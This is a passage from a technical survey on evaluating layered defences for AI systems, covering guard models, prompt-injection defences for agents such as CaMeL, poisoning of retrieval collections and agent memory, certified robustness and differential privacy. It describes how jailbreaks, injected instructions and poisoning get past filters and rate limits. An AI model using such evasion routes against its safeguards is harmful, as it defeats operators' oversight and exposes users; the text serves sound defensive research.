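Their method depends on how the guard model works. When it blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never passes the request to the chatbot. The researchers counted answers that exactly matched this message as the guard model's refusals. They then had a language model identify refusals among the remaining answers, which must have come from the chatbot. No refusal can belong to both groups, so the guard model's share is

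G/(G + M),

where G is the number of blocks and M the number of refusals by the chatbot. With 28 blocks and 34 refusals by the chatbot, for example, the share is 28/62, or 45%. The match has to be exact, since a looser comparison could count some of the chatbot's own refusals as blocks. Testers can apply the method to answers they have already stored.

The table shows the results for one guard model, WildGuard, in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

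| What the guard model could read | Blocks by the guard model | Refusals by the chatbot | Guard model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first setting, the request reached the chatbot through a kind of input that the guard model wasn't built to read. The guard model blocked no requests sent this way, whether harmful or harmless. Its decision didn't depend on what the request contained, so a better-trained guard model that also couldn't read this kind of input would do no better. The last setting can't occur in real use, because an operator receives only what the attacker sends.

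Zhang and colleagues planned this analysis after they had collected the first answers. They then registered its predictions and confirmed them on 20 further sets of results.

### Refusals and prevented harm

A guard model's share of refusals doesn't show how much harm it prevents. Some of the requests it blocks would have failed anyway, and some chatbots refuse far more than others without a guard model. Measuring the harm prevented requires comparing the same chatbot with and without the guard model. The next table gives this comparison for requests sent through the input that WildGuard can't read but the second guard model, GuardReasoner-VL, can.

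| Chatbot | Guard model | Guard model's share of refusals | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | WildGuard | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| InternVL3 | GuardReasoner-VL | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Pixtral | WildGuard | 0% | 60% | 59% |
| Pixtral | GuardReasoner-VL | 100% | 60% | 2% |

GuardReasoner-VL produced almost every refusal with both chatbots, but it prevented far more harm with Pixtral, which answered most of the requests when unprotected. WildGuard added no protection to either chatbot. With WildGuard in place, InternVL3 itself still refused 91 of the 100 requests, so a buyer who saw only that figure might have thought WildGuard worked well.

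The disguised requests show the same difference on a smaller scale. WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of them, but attack success fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points. Most of the other blocked requests would have failed even without WildGuard.

### When a test gives a defence too much information

A tester who disguises a harmful request has both the original and the disguised version. Some defences need the text of the request for internal steps, such as checking whether an answer to it is harmful, and the test software has to supply that text. If the software supplies the original, the defence gets information it wouldn't have when deployed.

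Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on ECSO, a defence that has the chatbot check its own answer and write a safer one if the first seems harmful. In the most extreme case, ECSO lowered attack success from 68% to 5% when the test supplied the original request. When the test supplied only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The researchers had collected those two results on different days, so changes in the chatbot could have caused part of the gap. They repeated four of the comparisons, testing both versions in a single round. The extra information still inflated ECSO's benefit by 23 to 49 points, compared with 33 to 60 before.

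They expected the inflation to come from the step that checks for harm, but supplying the original request to that step alone made no significant difference. Supplying it to the step that writes the new answer made a significant difference in the two cases where the overall effect was large. When that step received the original request, the chatbot was answering an undisguised request, so the test no longer measured how well ECSO handled the attack.

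Access to the original request affected the results of other defences to different degrees. It made WildGuard appear to reduce attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points, three to six times its real benefit. SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt several times and chooses among the answers by majority vote, did about as well with the original request as without it. In the realistic test, it cut one attack's success from 57% to 2%.

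This mistake is easy to make because ECSO's published code has only one field for the request, and a tester may fill it with the original request from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found a similar risk in how some other test software stores requests, but they found no other published result that it had inflated. A more adaptive attack wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test gives the defence the original request however the attack disguises it.

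### Switching defences on and off

Maiorano tested four simple services with different groups of defences switched on. One had no defences, one had only the filter for suspicious phrases, and one had only the limits on request rates, answer length and choice of model. The fourth had all of these defences, plus a login requirement for the service's tools and a filter that removes passwords and personal data. The table breaks down each service's vulnerable behaviours by kind.

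| Kind of weakness | No defences | Phrase filter | Limits | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The rate limits don't examine what a prompt asks for. They stopped jailbreaks in the first experiment only because the test software sent its attacks in quick succession from one address, and the service rejected any requests beyond five a second. In a second experiment, Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay within the limit, and none were blocked by it. The phrase filter blocked 10% of these prompts and 2% of reworded versions, so its perfect result in the first experiment was also misleading.

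Maiorano points out that an operator who later relaxes the rate limit for paying customers could expose information that the limit had been protecting by accident.

The design also makes it hard to separate the effects of some defences. Switching four groups of defences on and off would give 16 combinations, and Maiorano tested four. No service had only the phrase filter and the limits, so we can't tell exactly how those two interact. The login requirement and the data filter appear only in the full stack, so which of them removed the last six weaknesses can't be determined from the counts alone. It was probably the login requirement, since all six involved open access to tools. The three kinds of limit also always appeared together. Maiorano accepts that measuring interactions would require testing every combination.

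The choice of test case can also exaggerate an effect. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports that one language model refused a malicious add-on every time under one agent program, while the same attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time under two others. The paper then uses this case to test warning labels on incoming content because it showed the largest difference. An effect is easier to see in such a case, but its size there is a poor guide to the average benefit of a label.

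### A complete set of combinations

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tested all eight combinations of three defences for a system that uses a collection of documents to answer questions about UK building regulations. The attacker adds false documents to the collection. A source check excludes passages from documents that aren't on an approved list. A fact check compares stored relationships with trusted values, and an answer check withholds any answer it can't confirm from the cited text.

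The fact check made no measurable difference, so the table shows only the four combinations without it. An attack succeeded if the answer gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one.

| Layers in place | Attack success | Refused, attacked questions | Correct, attacked questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source check | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
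| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Both layers reduce attack success, but their effects partly overlap. The answer check lowers the attack success rate by 11.1 percentage points alone but by only 2.3 when added after the source check. Its Shapley value, the average of these two figures, is 6.7 of the 15.7 points that the layers remove together. The answer check also lowers the share of attacked questions answered correctly. That share falls by 37.5 points when the answer check is used alone and by 66.2 points when the source check is already in place, because the answer check then withholds many answers that would have been right.

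The source check's effect on correct answers also depends on which other layers are in place. It adds 43.5 points on its own, 14.8 with the answer check in place and 9.7 with both other layers in place.

Neither layer detected that information was false. The source check excluded every unapproved document without judging its content, and the answer check reported only that it couldn't confirm an answer, never that the evidence contradicted it. In the few attacks that still succeeded against the source check, the answers cited no false document. In two similar cases from a later run, the false claims had reached the model through summaries that the system had built from the documents and that no layer inspected. The attack success rate can therefore be zero even when the system produces many refusals and leaves a route unprotected.

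These results come from one system and one main kind of attack, but they fully show how the three layers combined in that system. Maiorano's four services did not allow such a full account.

### A better layer in the same place

Testing every combination of layers shows what happens when a layer is absent, but not whether improving it would help. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their gateway against prompt injection and got very different results depending on how they switched a layer off. They also tried keeping the layer and making it return a fixed answer. They surveyed 19 layered defences and found that 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating parts, and none used a fixed answer.

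Their gateway sent 7,453 doubtful prompts to a classifier, about 97% of them attacks. The researchers forced the classifier to label every prompt harmful, then every prompt harmless. The gateway's final decision changed for only 152 prompts, because its other rules blocked the rest either way. All 152 were attacks, so a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than one that labelled every prompt harmful.

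When the researchers installed a much stronger classifier in their own gateway, it correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway still blocked all of them. Developers of such a system would gain more from changing the rules for releasing prompts than from training a better classifier. The researchers also saw this effect in a simulated gateway made from public classifiers, whenever the earlier layers sent the last layer almost nothing but attacks.

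### The marginal cost in usefulness

Each added layer also has a cost, on harmless requests as well as attacks. Operators usually pay for tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the cost of four defences that protect an AI agent's long-term memory against false entries. The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, three times for each set-up. Only the defences changed, and there were no attacks.

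| Defence | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | +0.7 | 0% | Nothing |
| Origin check | +0.8 | 0% | Nothing |
| Model that checks new messages | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model that checks retrieved memories | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 points, so a small loss remains possible. Bhowmik doesn't treat the gains of 4.7 points as real benefits, because blocking one message changes which memories the agent stores afterwards. The origin check changed accuracy on one conversation by nine points, even though it couldn't block anything because the conversations contained no information about origin. The lack of a detectable loss with this check is therefore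 very weak evidence that it would preserve accuracy in use.

Some of the harm also did not show up in accuracy. The model that checked retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A blind review of 50 withheld memories found nothing wrong with 48, and 26 of those were relevant to the question. The agent usually answered correctly without them or would have been wrong anyway, but in three cases it no longer answered correctly. Accuracy might fall more on questions that depend on a single memory.

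An earlier version of the study reported that this defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the defended agent used a different language model from the undefended one. When Bhowmik changed the model without adding any defence, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and the remaining 1.5 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same error could have hidden a real loss of accuracy if the defended agent had used the better model.

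Together, the four defences used as many tokens as the sum of what each used alone, but the inconvenience to users doesn't always add up this way. Bhowmik's defences seldom blocked anything, so they had few chances to affect one another. But the seven-layer stack around Vicuna refused harmless requests that no layer had refused alone.

Bhowmik's study includes no attacks, so its figures can't show whether the protection is worth the drawbacks. To judge that, an operator needs measurements of both for the same defence, which Zhang and colleagues provide for GuardReasoner-VL. On the input that WildGuard couldn't read, GuardReasoner-VL cut attack success on Pixtral from 60% to 2%. It also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 81 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they are easily mistaken for harmful ones.

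## What can be proved instead of tested?

Attacks give a lower bound on the true risk, and certificates (proofs that cover every attack in a stated class) give an upper bound. Suppose an attack fools an image classifier on 30% of images, and a proof shows that no permitted change can fool it on another 45%. The true worst-case rate is then between 30% and 55%. Researchers can narrow that range with stronger attacks or better proofs.

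*Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) gives lower and upper limits on the worst-case error of several classifiers of handwritten digits. For one model, both limits were 4.4% under ℓ∞ changes, so the worst-case error is known. When the attacker could also use ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, the limits were 4.8% and 100%. The attacks had found few extra failures, but no proof ruled out that every image was vulnerable.

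### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a classifier g that comes with certificates. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common answer.

Suppose f gives the most common class with probability at least p_A, and each other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g's answer stays the same under every change to the image whose ℓ2 size is below

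R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who altered a single value by less than 64% of its range could not change the answer.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts its noisy copies only slightly. With two classes, the worst possible f for a given p_A has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the change δ. Even this f gives the original class on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted copies. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64 in the example. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so masked gradients can't make the certificate look better than it is.

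Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The estimate took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and leaves up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius this method can certify is about 3.8σ. The classifier also declines to answer when the vote is too close. An attacker can sometimes force this with a change inside the certified radius, so the certificate protects only against wrong answers.

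The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid sampling by building networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. They scaled this approach to models with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier models of this kind.

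These radii are still small. An attacker who spreads a change of size 1.5 evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph moves each value by about 1/255 of its range, while the classic image tests allow 8/255.

### A limit on membership inference

Differential privacy gives a certificate for the training data. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

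P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

An attacker who wants to know whether the record was in the data has to tell the two cases apart. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, use this to limit every membership inference attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify a member more than about 0.27% of the time (2.72 × 0.1% + 0.001%). The limit applies to each record separately, whatever else the attacker knows. It therefore protects the most exposed people as well as the average person, unlike the invented "name and shame" defence.

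The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, one of the settings in Waheed and colleagues' backdoor tests, the right-hand side is almost 3, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 1. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives a second inequality, with the two errors swapped, but it only lowers the maximum to 99.97%. A model trained at ε = 8 may still leak very little, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

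The reported value of ε also depends on the quality of the mathematical analysis. For the same private training on shopping records, Erlingsson and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 8,421 with the simplest analysis and 10 with a more refined one. Their attack found 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. By the inequality above, ε must be at least ln(7.8/5), or about 0.44, if sampling error is ignored. (Their own, looser formula gives 0.04.) The true value is therefore between about 0.44 and 10. When a buyer compares two products by their reported ε, the difference may come from the analyses instead of the privacy of the products.

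### How the guarantees add up

Unlike most defences, differential privacy has a rule for combinations. If an organisation releases k results from the same data, each with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the releases together satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of at most 10.

A more careful calculation gives a smaller total in exchange for a slightly larger δ. Kairouz and colleagues quote an earlier result that, after adding an extra δ′ to kδ, the total is at most

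kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)).

For the same hundred releases and δ′ = 0.00001, this is about 1.05 + 4.80 = 5.85. Kairouz and colleagues then found the exact limit, which no analysis can improve if it uses only each release's ε and δ.

These rules hold even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. They require independent random noise in each release, but they don't assume that attacks on different releases fail independently. Multiplying the miss rates of layered defences does require that assumption, which is usually false.

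Real systems often combine steps whose privacy is analysed in different ways, and converting these analyses to a common form loses precision. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss for systems that produce synthetic data. One of the forms it uses, Gaussian differential privacy, measures each step by a number μ, and two steps combine to √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Two steps with μ = 1 therefore combine to about 1.41, instead of the 2 that adding them would give. All such calculations assume that someone has counted every step that uses the private data.

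### Certificates for several kinds of change

A certificate covers only its own threat model. Private training, for instance, gives no guarantee against altered images and can even make such attacks easier. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, and points out that most research concerns classifiers and ℓ2 bounds. It suggests that developers aim to cover more kinds of attack and weigh the drawbacks of several certificates against the benefits.

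In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) found almost no overlap between two common certificates on CIFAR-10. A model trained for ℓ∞ certificates had ℓ2 certificates for only 6.0% of images, and a model trained for ℓ2 certificates had no ℓ∞ certificates. Training for both together did much better. But no method can certify more robustness than a model has, so Tramèr and Boneh's proof that on some tasks no model can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes also limits certificates.

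If one model has certificates for an image against two kinds of change, an attacker who can choose either kind can't succeed on that image. This guarantee doesn't carry over when each certificate belongs to a different model. In randomised smoothing, uniform noise suits ℓ1 changes and Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 changes, so a developer who wants certificates for both ends up with two smoothed classifiers, which may disagree. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives rules for combining their predictions and certificates.

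Separate certificates are also not enough when the attacker makes both changes at once. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) considers a safety classifier that receives a picture and a text. The two may be harmful together even if each is harmless alone, so proving that the classifier handles each input correctly does not prove that it handles the pair correctly. The paper derives a single certificate that covers changes to both at once.

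*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives similar guarantees against attackers who tamper with both training data and later inputs, the combination that made Pang and colleagues' attacks so effective. The guarantees hold for a limited number of added or deleted training examples and a limited ℓ2 change to the test image. The paper uses the mathematics of differential privacy to account for both kinds of tampering together. It describes the guarantees as workable for moderate amounts of tampering, with some loss of accuracy. Its experiments include handwritten digits, which are far simpler than most real inputs.

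A proof can also fail to match the program that runs the model. Many certificates treat a network's calculations as exact, although computers round them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) extends a certificate to allow for rounding. Its experiments run the models without TensorFlow, a common software library, because it rounds some tiny numbers to zero and the proof doesn't cover that.

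### A cleaning step that breaks a privacy proof

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing near-duplicates from training data can void the guarantee of differential privacy for the system as a whole. Developers often remove near-duplicates because models memorise repeated records more, and earlier research had recommended combining this step with differential privacy.

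DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, limits the influence of each record in the data it receives. Removing duplicates beforehand lets one record decide whether many others reach the algorithm:

1. Two data sets differ only in whether they contain one photograph, the target.
2. Both also contain 256 images supplied by an attacker. Each resembles the target closely enough to count as its duplicate, but they don't count as duplicates of each other.
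3. If the target is present, the cleaning step treats the images as copies and removes them. If the target is absent, they all stay.
4. The cleaned data sets now differ in about 256 images. DP-SGD's proof promises to hide a difference of one.

The attacker then only needs to find out whether the finished model learned from the supplied images. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 128 models, some trained with the target in the original data and some without it. When the proof for DP-SGD gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, they estimated that the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. In the earlier example, an ε of 1 limits an attack to 0.27% true positives, while an ε of 7.5 sets practically no limit.

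The exact estimates need some caution, because counting mistakes over 128 models can't directly demonstrate a finite ε above about ln 128, or 4.9. The larger figures must therefore depend on further statistical assumptions. The main conclusion doesn't depend on them, because step 4 already shows that the proof doesn't apply to the original data. The proof and the code contained no errors, but the proof was about the cleaned data set and not the data the developer collected, which is what people's privacy depends on.

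Debenedetti and colleagues also measured the effect on models without private training. The table shows the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues developed the poisoning attack.

| Attack | Duplicates kept | All duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary membership inference | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Poisoning, one added example | 18.0% | 89.8% |
| Poisoning, several added examples | 30.5% | 0.1% |
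| Attack adapted to the cleaning step | – | 99.6% |

The adapted poisoning attack needed only one added example. A tester who used the usual several identical examples would have wrongly concluded that removing duplicates stops the attack completely. The cleaning step deletes those copies whether or not the target is present, so the attacker learns nothing.

Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to remove duplicates. Otherwise, models memorise repeated records, and the guarantee of private training weakens rapidly as the number of copies grows. That leak affects ordinary data, whereas the leak created by removing duplicates requires an attacker to plant examples.

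### Leaks through other defences

Filters on a model's output can leak too. Some systems stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. If such a system produces a given passage, the passage can't have been in the data, and if it refuses to complete an obvious repetition, the passage probably was. Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 private encryption keys to a simulated filter of this kind and recovered about 90% of them. Private training would not have helped, because the model was never trained on the keys.

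Defences against evasion can leak information about a system's users. One such defence stores every user's queries and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one, since attackers tend to send many similar images. An attacker can submit a picture and learn from a rejection that someone else has already sent it. In a test with 1,000 submitted images and 1,000 others, this attack classified every image correctly. A defence that kept each user's history separate would avoid the leak, but attackers could then evade it by opening several accounts.

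### Proofs for the whole pipeline

One remedy is to include the cleaning step in the proof. In *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) use how much one record can change the cleaned data to calculate the extra privacy loss. For some steps, the extra loss is small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records have a missing value and the developer fills each gap with the average. Under the paper's assumptions, the privacy parameter for a mechanism that adds Laplace noise is multiplied by 1 + 2 × 50/(1,000 − 50), an increase of about 11%.

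When duplicates are removed, the loss depends on the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. It is modest for most natural data, but in the worst case one record can cause all the others to be removed, and the analysis then gives no useful guarantee. Hu and colleagues consider such data sets of little practical interest. That is reasonable for data nobody has tampered with, but the attack on DP-SGD works by creating this kind of data. Hu and colleagues also describe a procedure that restores a guarantee for every possible data set. It privately checks whether the data look too unusual and, if they do, gives no result.

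Developers can instead clean the data with private methods and add the privacy loss from each step to the total, as Ganev and colleagues do, or choose the cleaning rules from public data. In any case, they need to disclose what they did. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) proposes a public register whose most detailed entries would state whether the privacy calculation included data cleaning, exploration and the choice of settings.

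### Agents that can't follow injected instructions

These methods are far from able to prove that a large language model will ignore every malicious instruction. Some designers of AI agents therefore restrict what the system around the model can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025 to counter prompt injection.

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL uses two language models. The first reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, without seeing any untrusted text. The second extracts the values the program needs from emails, web pages and similar material, but it can't give instructions to the first. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with information such as its origin, and checks the labels against written policies before it calls any tool.

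Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in yesterday's meeting notes. Injected text in the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already written when the agent reads the notes. But it can still change the address. CaMeL stops this only if a policy forbids sending the report to an address from an untrusted source, and such a policy may also block the user's legitimate request. The design also doesn't guarantee that a summary of the notes is true, because a false summary requires no forbidden action.

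*CapLite* (2026) compares CaMeL with four other defences for agents that use small language models. An undefended agent used 28,000 tokens per task.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | About the same | 20 | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |

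Attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 20 of 13,935 attempts, or about 0.14%. The defences that completed more tasks also let more attacks through. CapLite, the paper's own proposal, did best on security and cost, but other researchers may find attacks that its designers didn't try.

Defences with such guarantees can reduce an agent's usefulness much more than other defences do. On new injection cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, so the security gap between the two defences may be a difference of two successful attacks. The gap in completed tasks is too large to be explained by the small sample.

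Part of CaMeL's loss in performance comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding how to use it, while CaMeL's planner has to write code for that output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results on two benchmarks. The paper describes writing them as a modest, one-time job, but a poor score may still partly reflect missing documentation. It also extends CaMeL to teams of agents by restricting the messages between them, because protecting each agent separately does not restrict those messages.

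## What does a sound evaluation procedure consist of?

No certificate covers every attack on a deployed system, so operators still depend on tests. Most of the mistakes described so far are easier to prevent when planning a test than to correct afterwards. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in each paper.

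The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a five-step sequence in its *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this sequence. In its version, the developer first states which attacker and which harm the safeguards must address. The developer then describes the safeguards, tests them (steps 3 and 4), and argues that they are good enough. The longer procedure below adds what this sequence needs when defences interact.

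### Nine steps

1. State the threat model, including combined routes. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, nobody can show that a claim about a defence is false. Pang and colleagues' joint attacks are the reason to list combinations too.
2. Choose the estimand before seeing any results, as Chouldechova and colleagues' work on valid comparisons implies. For a stack, this means deciding between the three quantities that Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish, and fixing the attacker's budget. A tester who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering number.
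3. Attack the undefended system several times with different seeds, the numbers that determine a search's random choices. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the attack works on a similar model without the defence, because otherwise its failure against the defence means nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs add an estimate of how much results vary by chance.
4. Attack the assembled system with attacks adapted to it, and state the budget. Carlini and colleagues want the attacker to have access to the full defence from end to end. They also suggest two quick checks. Doubling the length of the search shouldn't raise the success rate, and relaxing the limits on the attacker should, eventually to 100%. Zimmermann and colleagues' planted weakness is a stricter check.
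5. Switch the defences on and off to find their marginal effects. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing components, and ask designers who combine several defences to explain why the combination is useful. Counting a guard model's share of refusals can help explain the results but can't replace this comparison.
6. Measure false refusals and the risks that the defences weren't meant to address. Waheed and colleagues' library does the second for some risks. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how accuracy on ordinary inputs changes as the defence gets stricter.
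7. Check the grader, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Arp and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of labels by hand. They also warn against dropping uncertain cases from the test data, because the remaining cases no longer represent the problem.
8. Report intervals and scope. Readers need the model versions, the attacks with all their settings, the budgets and the defences in place to judge whether a result applies to their own system.
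9. Retest after changes to the model, the defences or the known attacks. Clymer and colleagues take from the institute's guidance the point that safeguards can weaken after release, when many more people start looking for ways around them.

The proposals disagree about how much the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, which suits a claim about the defence itself. Clymer and colleagues require only that testers know at least as much as the novices they represent, which suits an estimate of harm from a particular group. The proposals also differ on whether to test everything at once, since Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately. Their safety case concerns only risk, so a chatbot that refused every request would satisfy it, and an operator has to add step 6 from elsewhere.

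Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically, because some useless defences would pass every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not pass them all.

### A design with 96 runs

Suppose an operator has three defences, each of which can be on or off. This gives 2³ = 8 configurations. With four attacks and three seeds, the full experiment takes 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 runs. At least one of the attacks should combine two routes. Every run uses the same 100 targets, and the operator saves the result for each target to calculate the worst case.

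Most of the work goes into adapting four attacks to eight configurations, which makes 32 adaptations. The experiment can also require a lot of computing. If each attack may use 800 queries per target, the limit in Nasr and colleagues' tests of agents, the experiment needs up to 7.68 million queries.

A half-size design tests only four configurations and takes 48 runs. In one common version, the operator tests each defence alone and then all three together. The table shows an example of how this can go wrong, in which A does nothing, while B and C each close one of two equally good routes.

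| Defences in place (invented figures) | Best attack's success rate | In the half-size design? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | No |
| A | 80% | Yes |
| B | 80% | Yes |
| C | 80% | Yes |
| A and B | 80% | No |
| A and C | 80% | No |
| B and C | 20% | No |
| A, B and C | 20% | Yes |

The average effect of a defence is the mean success rate without it minus the mean success rate with it. In the full design, this is 65 − 65 = 0 points for A, and 80 − 50 = 30 points for B and for C. In the half-size design, the result for A is

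(80 + 80)/2 − (80 + 20)/2 = 30 points,

the same as for B and C. The operator would credit a useless defence with a third of the protection.

This happens because the half-size design can't separate A's average effect from the interaction between B and C. It also mixes B's effect with the interaction between A and C, and C's effect with the interaction between A and B. The other four configurations have the same problem with the sign reversed, so A would appear to raise the success rate by 30 points. Neither half contains both the undefended system and the full stack, so neither measures how much protection the stack gives.

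An operator who can't do 96 runs could test the undefended system, the full stack, and the stack with each defence removed in turn. These five configurations take 60 runs. In the example, they would correctly show that removing A changes nothing and that removing B or C raises the success rate to 80%. They don't show what each defence does alone, so they aren't enough to calculate every interaction or the Shapley values. But the reduction in testing grows quickly with the size of the stack. With ten defences, this design needs 12 configurations instead of 1,024.

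Three seeds give an imprecise estimate. If their success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the 95% interval for the mean extends about 7.5 points in each direction. With six seeds and the same standard deviation, it extends about 3 points. The full design yields seven effects per attack (three for single defences, three for pairs and one for the trio), or 28 in all. If none of these effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 76%. The operator should therefore name in advance the few comparisons that matter.

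### How much does a clean result show?

Suppose 100 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

After 100 clean attempts, the tester can say with one-sided 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. The limit for n clean attempts is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean attempts.

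A success rate of 3% can still be dangerous if the attacker keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about 95% for p = 3% and k = 100. Even if all 100 attempts in a test fail, the attacker could still have a success rate high enough to probably succeed within the next 100.

The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. If half the targets have a success rate of 2% per attempt and the rest are immune, the average is 1%. The formula predicts that 100 attempts on each target will break 63% of them, but the true figure is 43%. The formula can also underestimate success, because an attacker who learns from failures improves with each attempt. Measuring success after several different numbers of attempts avoids relying on the formula.

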